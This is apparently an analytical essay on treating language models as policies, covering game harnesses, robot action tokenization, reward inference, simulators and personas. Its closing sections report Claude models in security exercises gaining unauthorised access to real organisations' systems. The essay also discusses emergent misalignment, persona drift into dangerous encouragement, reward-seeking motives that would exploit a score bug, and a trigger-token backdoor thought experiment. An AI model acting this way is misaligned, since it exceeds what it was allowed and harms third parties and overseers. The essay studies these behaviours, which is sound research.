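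In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the near-perfect score to the harness. The harness accounts for the last 37 points, but no harness change explains the standard score's rise from 62.7% to 70.3% between the two Astra models. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to every user but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

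GPT-6 Astra's notes contain explicit plans, such as extending one mechanism to length 3, retracting another to length 2, then shortening the first to length 1. With the adapter and the highest reasoning effort, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This would have been hard to predict from the older models that stopped exploring after a few buttons in bandit games.

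A model that can run code can also write a planner. In a third harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to solve a maze, added rules for combat and moving patrols as it met them, and checked the program's predictions against the game. In Schema, a harness Zeng and colleagues built around the same idea, the model writes a game's rules as a program, tests it against everything observed so far and uses it to search for a plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's harness, though the higher score counts the better of two attempts at games that first scored below 80. The same weights still produced the program, the predictions and the plan one token at a time.

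We can't tell from these scores how much planning happens within a single pass through the network and how much happens in notes or code. The games are also easier to plan in than most real environments, because their rules are deterministic, their goals are fixed, and nothing moves until the agent has chosen its next action.

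## Should robot movements be predicted as tokens?

Unlike a game agent, a robot arm can't pause between moves, because its motors need new commands many times a second. Each command is a list of real numbers, such as the angle of every joint. The simplest method is regression, in which the network outputs these numbers directly and is trained to minimise the squared error.

Regression has trouble when several movements are equally good. Suppose half the demonstrators moved the hand 10 cm to the left of a cup and half 10 cm to the right. The output with the lowest squared error is the average, which goes straight into the cup. *X-DiffVLA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason to avoid regression when the data contain many kinds of movement.

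Most current robot policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands that often covers about a second. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and the policy then chooses another based on new camera images. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) states that chunks make movements more consistent over time and reduce compounding error.

### One token per number

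Google's RT-2 (2023) and the open model OpenVLA (2024) turned movement into tokens by binning, as Gato did. They used 256 equal bins for each number. Both built on a model already trained on images and text, and *VLANeXt Family* (2026) explains that such systems reuse rarely needed text tokens for the bins. If a coordinate covers 10 cm, each bin is 0.39 mm wide, so rounding to the centre of a bin introduces an error of at most 0.2 mm. A softmax over bins can also give left and right a probability of 50% each, so sampling picks one of them rather than their average.

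The drawback is the number of tokens. An arm controlled in seven dimensions (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper) at 50 commands a second needs 7 × 50 = 350 tokens for each second of movement, and two arms need 700.

Frequent commands also make the tokens harder to learn from. At 50 commands a second, most numbers barely change from one command to the next, so a model can get a low loss by copying earlier tokens from the recorded prefix. As in the star graph, this shortcut removes most of the training signal. Pertsch and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer trained to draw a smooth curve through four given points. They varied the number of samples along the curve from 25 to 800. The error rose steeply with more samples, although the curves were no more complicated, and eventually the model just repeated its first value.

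### Compressing the movement first

FAST removes the repetition before the model sees the tokens. It works like JPEG image compression:

1. Rescale each dimension so that nearly all recorded values lie between −1 and 1.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a dimension's values over the chunk as a sum of waves. The slow waves describe the overall shape and the fast ones describe sudden changes.
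3. Multiply the size of each wave by 10 and round to a whole number. Most of the fast waves become zero.
4. List the numbers for all dimensions, with the slowest waves first.
5. Merge common combinations into single tokens by byte-pair encoding, the method that many language models use to build their vocabularies from text.

For example, a joint that moves through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has wave sizes of 0.50, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. Step 3 turns these into 5, −2, 0 and 0. Reversing the steps gives 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38, so two nonzero numbers are enough to approximately recover the movement.

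FAST reduced a second of shirt folding with two arms from 700 tokens to 53. It reduced a second of movement with one arm, at 5 commands a second, from 35 tokens to 20. It produced roughly 30 tokens per arm per second at most command rates, which suggests that the token count depends more on the movement than on the command rate.

Policies trained with FAST learned to fold T-shirts at 50 commands a second and to clear a table at 20 commands a second, while policies trained with plain bins made no progress on either task. Leaving out step 5 made the FAST policies worse, but they still did better than the policies with plain bins.

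### From noise to a movement

The main alternative, flow matching, never converts the movement into tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, describe a policy that generates each chunk as follows:

1. A large vision-language model encodes the camera images and the instruction.
2. The program fills a whole chunk with random numbers.
3. A second network, the action head, receives this noisy chunk, the robot's current state and the encoded scene. It outputs a direction of change for every number in the chunk.
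4. The program moves each number a quarter of the way in that direction.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 until it has made four moves, the program sends the commands to the robot.

To train the action head, a developer takes a recorded chunk $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and a time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A.$$

The network receives $A^\tau$ and learns to predict $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recording. If the recorded value is 0.6 and the noise is −0.2, the direction is 0.8, and adding 0.2 four times takes the noise to the recorded value.

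This training also minimises squared error, but the model can avoid the average because the noisy chunk gives a clearer indication of the intended movement at each step. Let −1 mean left of the cup and +1 mean right. At the start, the noise contains no information about the recording, so the best prediction points towards the average, 0. After a small move, a value above 0 is more likely to have come from a recording of +1, so the prediction shifts towards +1, and each further move strengthens the shift. With enough small moves, noise that starts above 0 ends at +1 and noise that starts below 0 ends at −1.

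With a single full-length move, every chunk would end up at the average, which may be why the number of moves matters so much for some models. In *ActionCache* (Oi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), cutting the robot model π0.5 from ten moves to one lowered its success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 38.8% to 6.8%. When the single move started from a partly finished chunk saved in a similar earlier situation, the success rate was 41.0%.

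A flow-matching model is still a policy, because it defines a probability distribution over action chunks given the images, the instruction and the robot's state. Its randomness comes from sampling noise instead of tokens, and training it on demonstrations is behaviour cloning. But it is not a next-token predictor, because it has no vocabulary or softmax over actions and produces all the numbers in a chunk together. The probability of a chunk is also not a simple product of the network's outputs, which makes the policy gradient harder to compute.

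Using tokens and predicting autoregressively are also separate choices. *HiFlow* (Yashima, Seno and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoregressive policy without tokens, which predicts coarse averages of a movement and then refines them. A network can also use tokens without autoregression by predicting all the tokens of a chunk at once.

### Tokens against flow matching

Pertsch and colleagues trained π0, an earlier model from the company Physical Intelligence, with FAST and with flow matching. With less than 50 hours of data, the two performed about equally well. On the larger table-clearing dataset, the FAST version needed a third as many training steps. On the full collection of about 10,000 hours, the FAST version matched the flow-matching version with a fifth of the computing time. In one set of tests, it also followed spoken-style instructions more closely than the flow-matching version,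 which often failed to follow them.

In use, flow matching took about 100 milliseconds to generate one second of movement, compared with 750 for FAST. The FAST version ran a 2-billion-parameter network once for each of 30 to 60 tokens, while the flow-matching version ran a 300-million-parameter action head for ten steps. At FAST's speed per token, generating the 350 tokens from plain binning would take more than four seconds. FAST's slower generation did no harm on tasks where the objects stayed still, but it could on faster tasks.

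These comparisons change two things at once, since the FAST version is both discrete and sequential. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by training several outputs on the same vision-language model and data. The table shows success rates on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, with 512 plain bins per number.

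| Output | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Bins, revised over several rounds | 53.9% |
| Flow matching | 52.7% |
| Bins, all at once | 49.2% |
| Bins, one command after another | 48.3% |
| Regression | 38.8% |

The top two scores are too close to rank, since each comes from five runs of 500 episodes. The methods had similar average prediction errors, and lower error didn't consistently go with higher success, so precision was not the problem with bins.

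Choosing the bins independently hurt performance. Suppose going left of the cup is slightly more likely in the early part of a chunk, and going right is slightly more likely in the later part. Picking the most likely bin at every position sends the hand left and then back into the cup. Choosing the bins in order helps because each choice depends on the earlier ones. Revising the whole chunk helps for the same reason, and it reduced such conflicts about fivefold compared with choosing all the bins at once.

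All the scores for bins in the table also rely on guidance, which favours choices that the current observation makes more likely. At the strength used here, the program replaces each bin's probability $p$ with $p^3/q^2$ and rescales, where $q$ is the model's probability without the observation. If going left rather than right has a probability of 0.45 with the camera image and 0.3 without it, guidance raises it to about 0.75. Without guidance, success fell to 27.1% for bins chosen all at once and 42.8% for commands chosen in order, but only to 52.3% for repeated revision. On RoboCasa, bins chosen all at once beat regression only with guidance, although Yi and colleagues conclude that they do so consistently.

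### Better tokens and larger models

FAST's tokens describe waves, which aren't necessarily easy for a language model to predict in order. *Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) presents CATOK, a tokenizer that learns a more suitable order. One network compresses a chunk of movement into a few tokens, such as 16, and a flow-matching network turns them back into movement. Training hides the tokens from this second network one by one, starting with the first, as it turns noise into a movement. The first tokens are therefore available only while the rough shape forms, and the last ones can add detail.

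The robot policy then predicts these tokens from left to right, and the flow-matching network converts them into commands in a single step. One step may be enough because the tokens already determine which movement to make.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, CATOK succeeded 95.9% of the time and FAST 95.5%. On a real arm, CATOK led by 20 percentage points in each of three groups of tasks, such as 65% to 45% when the positions of cups and plates varied. CATOK also generated actions at 1.7 times FAST's speed, and on one simulated benchmark it matched FAST's best result with about half the training steps. But the experiments compare tokenizers only with one another, so they don't show whether CATOK would beat an ordinary flow-matching policy.

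ScaleVLA has the opposite limitation, because all its models use flow matching. Yu and colleagues kept the action head's design fixed and varied the vision-language model from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. With 100 demonstrations per task, success on their version of RoboCasa was 54.9% for the largest model and 43–46% for the others. On a real robot that had to plug in a charger, the largest model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and a 2-billion-parameter model in 4. A smaller model with earlier training on robot data succeeded in 8, so increasing model size was not the only way to improve performance.

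ScaleVLA shows how flow matching makes a large model practical for control. The 552-billion-parameter model encodes the scene once per chunk of actions and generates no text, and only some of its parameters are active for each token. Generating a chunk took 216 milliseconds on four high-end processors, compared with 115 milliseconds for a 2-billion-parameter model on one. With autoregressive output, the large model would have to run again for every action token.

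### Which results carry over?

Long token sequences are slow on any benchmark because of how the model generates them, but the ranking by success rate depends on the benchmark. In the CATOK experiments, plain bins scored 68.7% on LIBERO, far below FAST, but 44.8% on SimplerEnv, close to FAST's 46.9%. Copying earlier tokens was probably less of a problem on SimplerEnv because the policies learned from recordings with only 5 commands a second.

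Scores can also differ more between laboratories than between methods. FAST scored 95.5% on LIBERO, but a FAST version of π0 scored 85.5% in Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026), *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The paper's own tokens, which encode the positions and speeds at the ends of short curves, reached 95.4%. Its best result, 98.7%, came from a flow-matching policy that used the same curves only as an extra training objective.

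Regression can also work better when the right movement is fairly clear. *Mag-VLA* (2026) compares regression with flow matching for a pair of robot arms that steer a microrobot with magnets. Regression had a typical error of 80 motor units, compared with 141 for flow matching. However, the test measured distance from recorded movements, which regression is trained to minimise, rather than whether the robot completed its task.

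Some developers now use tokens for training and flow matching for control. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that π0.5 is first trained to predict FAST tokens and gains a flow-matching action head only in a later stage. Training through a new action head from the start tends to be slower and can damage what the vision-language model has already learned. Another version trains both together but blocks the action head's updates from reaching the larger model. An experiment in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) offers some support for combining the two methods. Pre-training on FAST tokens slightly improved a model that later used a continuous action head, while models that kept predicting FAST tokens did much worse.

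## Does calling a model a policy tell us what it is trying to do?

A player in our text adventure who always takes the brass key may want to win, may just like keys, or may be copying someone who took them. The policy is the same in each case, so calling a model a policy doesn't attribute any particular goal to it.

### A reward for every policy

If the reward is zero for everything, all policies earn the same return and are therefore optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. One of the first papers on the subject, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposes choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones.

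That approach assumes the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption, so the observer has to infer both a reward and a planner, the procedure (good or bad) that turns the reward into a policy. Each of these pairs fits any policy perfectly:

- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
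- The reward is always 0, and the planner ignores it and outputs the observed policy.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

More observation can't decide between these pairs of goals and planning methods, because each pair reproduces the whole policy. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. A program for any of these pairs needs only the policy and a few extra lines, while an account that separates sensible goals from mistakes needs more detail. A player who wants to win and plans well also behaves the same as one who wants to lose and plans backwards, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions, such as which actions count as mistakes. Their argument about simplicity depends on using a "reasonable"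 programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely.

The reward that Rafailov and colleagues calculate backwards from a language model's logits has the same weakness: it fits the policy because they derived it from the policy.

### Changing the circumstances

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced the heater on Lambert's thermostat with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on below 70°F and make the room colder, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would soon turn it off. If we removed the lock from the door in the text adventure, a player who wants to get through would ignore the key, while a player who likes keys would still take it.

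A complete policy already specifies what the model does after every possible text, so such tests don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The tests help because an observer has seen only a small part of the policy. A goal inferred from that part is a useful description if it correctly predicts the rest.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on gpt-oss-20b, the model whose changing preferences Okcu and colleagues tracked. The model saw a whole grid and had to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

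With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Assuming the model is trying to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of its behaviour, but not all of it. The rest could be a habit learned from text in which keys usually matter. Failures are harder to interpret. Accuracy also fell on larger grids with more walls, and it's hard to tell whether the model couldn't find the way or wasn't trying to.

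Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. They discuss a mouse that runs towards cheese in a maze. It may want that piece, any cheese, or a full stomach, and each of these goals can be divided further. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so we can't tell from the mouse's behaviour whether it is looking for cheese. Further experiments, such as replacing the cheese with bread, would settle some of these questions, but others would always remain. To predict a model's behaviour, it may be enough to separate the goals that would lead to different actions in the situations we care about.

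### Predictor or simulator?

It is also unclear whose goals to look for in a pre-trained model, since the people who wrote its training text wanted incompatible things. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, including any contradictions. Each article lists ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

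Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A linear classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it wrote that author's statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, because its articles contradict one another, but within an article it infers what kind of author is writing and continues accordingly. On this description, a language model is a predictor that contains models of agents but is not itself an agent.

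Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, prefer to call the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. In their example, a chatbot plays 20 questions and has to think of an object for the user to guess. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones without first choosing an object, so if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, the model keeps a distribution over characters that narrows as the text grows, rather than committing to one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could commit to an object by writing it in a hidden monologue. Current reasoning models have somewhere to do this.

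On this account, a character can have goals as a character in a play does, but the simulator has none. Threats from a base model do not reveal its true self, because it could equally well produce a kind character. Shanahan and colleagues add that the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once the character can send emails.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* objects that the word "simulator" suggests a single simulated world. When a model continues the opening of a news story, its prediction averages over many possible writers and newspapers, and may never narrow to one of them. Shanahan and colleagues allow for this with their distribution over characters, and a reply to the essay interprets the term the same way. Another reply defends the word because it separates the model from its characters. People who think only of a predictor may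 start to ask whether the model wants to make its text easier to predict, although pre-training never rewards it for doing so.

The essay's other objection is that a model can predict well and still generate very strange text. Suppose we add a token to the vocabulary that never occurs in the training data, and give it a probability of 1% at every position. This adds only −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 to the loss per token. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, the chance that the new token appears is

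$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996.$$

If no training document contains a particular token, the model's behavior after that token doesn't affect its prediction loss. The model could behave like a careful assistant until the token appears and do anything afterwards.

The added loss is small per token, but over a document of 1,000 tokens it totals about 10, a large error by the whole-trajectory measures that Foster and colleagues use. The essay's second example doesn't need this extra loss. Suppose every document starts with 30 tokens that are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which are random. A hash is easy to check but practically impossible to reverse, so the model can't generate a hash first and then the tokens that match it. But it can detect that the two don't match. Training documents never contain such a mismatch, so the loss doesn't constrain what the model does after one.

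A model with perfect loss would generate exactly the training distribution, but to do so it would have to reverse the hash. Low loss therefore leaves some of any real model's behaviour during generation undetermined, and calling the model a simulator doesn't tell us what that behaviour will be. The essay doesn't show that real models behave this way. It mentions that they often fall into repetitive loops, but only as a possible example of the problem.

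### Building a maximiser out of a predictor

*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* argues that it is easy to turn a sequence model into an agent. A developer trains the model on states, actions and rewards, has it predict the total future reward after each possible action, and carries out the action with the highest predicted total. This resembles the planner that Janner and colleagues built. The essay calls the result an evidential decision theorist, an agent that picks the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. According to the essay, such an agent would be expected to seek power like any other utility maximiser.

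A long reply to the essay discusses where the predictions come from and how they can be wrong. Suppose the agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and the model wrongly predicts that taking the ten will earn nothing. The agent takes the five every time, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake. Occasional random actions during training would solve this. The predictions can also fail if the model learned from an expert who had information that the agent lacks, as in the example of the prize and the frog. The reply compares this to avoiding the doctor because people who go to the doctor tend to be ill. It also expresses doubt that these designs tell us anything new about building one kind of decision theorist rather than another.

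Even if the predictions are good, the essay establishes less than its title suggests. It shows that a predictor can be part of an agent with a goal, but not that the predictor already had that goal. The program that compares the predictions does the maximising, and the developer supplies the reward. The same network could be used in a program that picks the lowest prediction.

### After reinforcement learning

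Reinforcement learning can score a continuation by its effects, which pre-training never does, so the agent description is more plausible for current models than for purely pre-trained ones. But knowing the reward doesn't tell us the model's goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that an AI might pursue reward itself, follow a collection of context-dependent habits, or have some unrelated long-term aim. All of these can produce behaviour that training favours.

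In the text adventure, one player may want to win, another may want a high score, and a third may take every key out of habit. Training reinforces all three as long as taking the key leads to a win and winning raises the score. If a bug later lets players edit their scores, only the player who wants a high score has a reason to use it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* likewise argues that motives that were indistinguishable in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about means, but adds that several similar motives share this advantage.

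*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the simulator view to trained assistants. It proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training mainly refines one of them, the Assistant. It cites experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. On this account, training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have written the training answers, and writing insecure code on request is no sign of malice.

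They also started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. This goal is a stock example from stories about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that training would have rewarded it. A model's statements about its goals may therefore come from fiction.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network only runs the Assistant character, as an operating system runs a program, or has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment on a related question. The researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a false claim. If the model predicts what Qwen3 would do, it should act as if the claim were true. It did so moderately when the false belief was harmless, much less when acting on it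 would have harmed the user, and not at all when the statement appeared only in the prompt. So predicting a character explains at most part of the model's behaviour.

The character is also not completely stable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually gave dangerous encouragement. Keeping the model's internal activity within a normal range reduced the harm.

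### When the text is wrong

The state in the token-level decision process is only the text, which may misdescribe the world. If the prompt in our adventure wrongly describes the alarm as disconnected, the policy that is best according to the text opens the door and sets off the alarm. A good agent therefore has to treat the prompt as fallible evidence about the world.

Suppose 99% of prompts that describe a simulation are correct, so the odds of a simulation start at 99 to 1. The agent then sees three independent signs that are each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds become 99 to 1,000, so the probability that the environment is real is 91%.

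Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models failed to make this kind of correction, or made it and carried on. The models were taking part in security exercises, and their prompts described a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

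In July, Anthropic said the models apparently thought their targets were part of the exercise. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

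A harmful action like this could come from a careful agent with a false belief or from a reckless agent with a true one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why these cases are harder to tell apart in language models than in animals. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer from its actions whether it has noticed food, but researchers disagree about what, if anything, language models want.

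Anthropic tried to separate the explanations by editing the record and running the model again from the same point. At one such point, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs, rising to 88% when Anthropic added stronger signs that it was. The model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. But the facts did affect its behavior. When the record included an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

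The model's own earlier actions also seem to have influenced what it did. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three more of the model's turns followed. Anthropic found the same effect in the two other incidents it studied closely, but the models in those incidents treated the evidence about their surroundings differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its surroundings were real, though in most reruns it continued.

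Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks, and describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing those tasks. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after writing that their environment was simulated. This time they were right, so we can't tell from this test what they would do if they were wrong.
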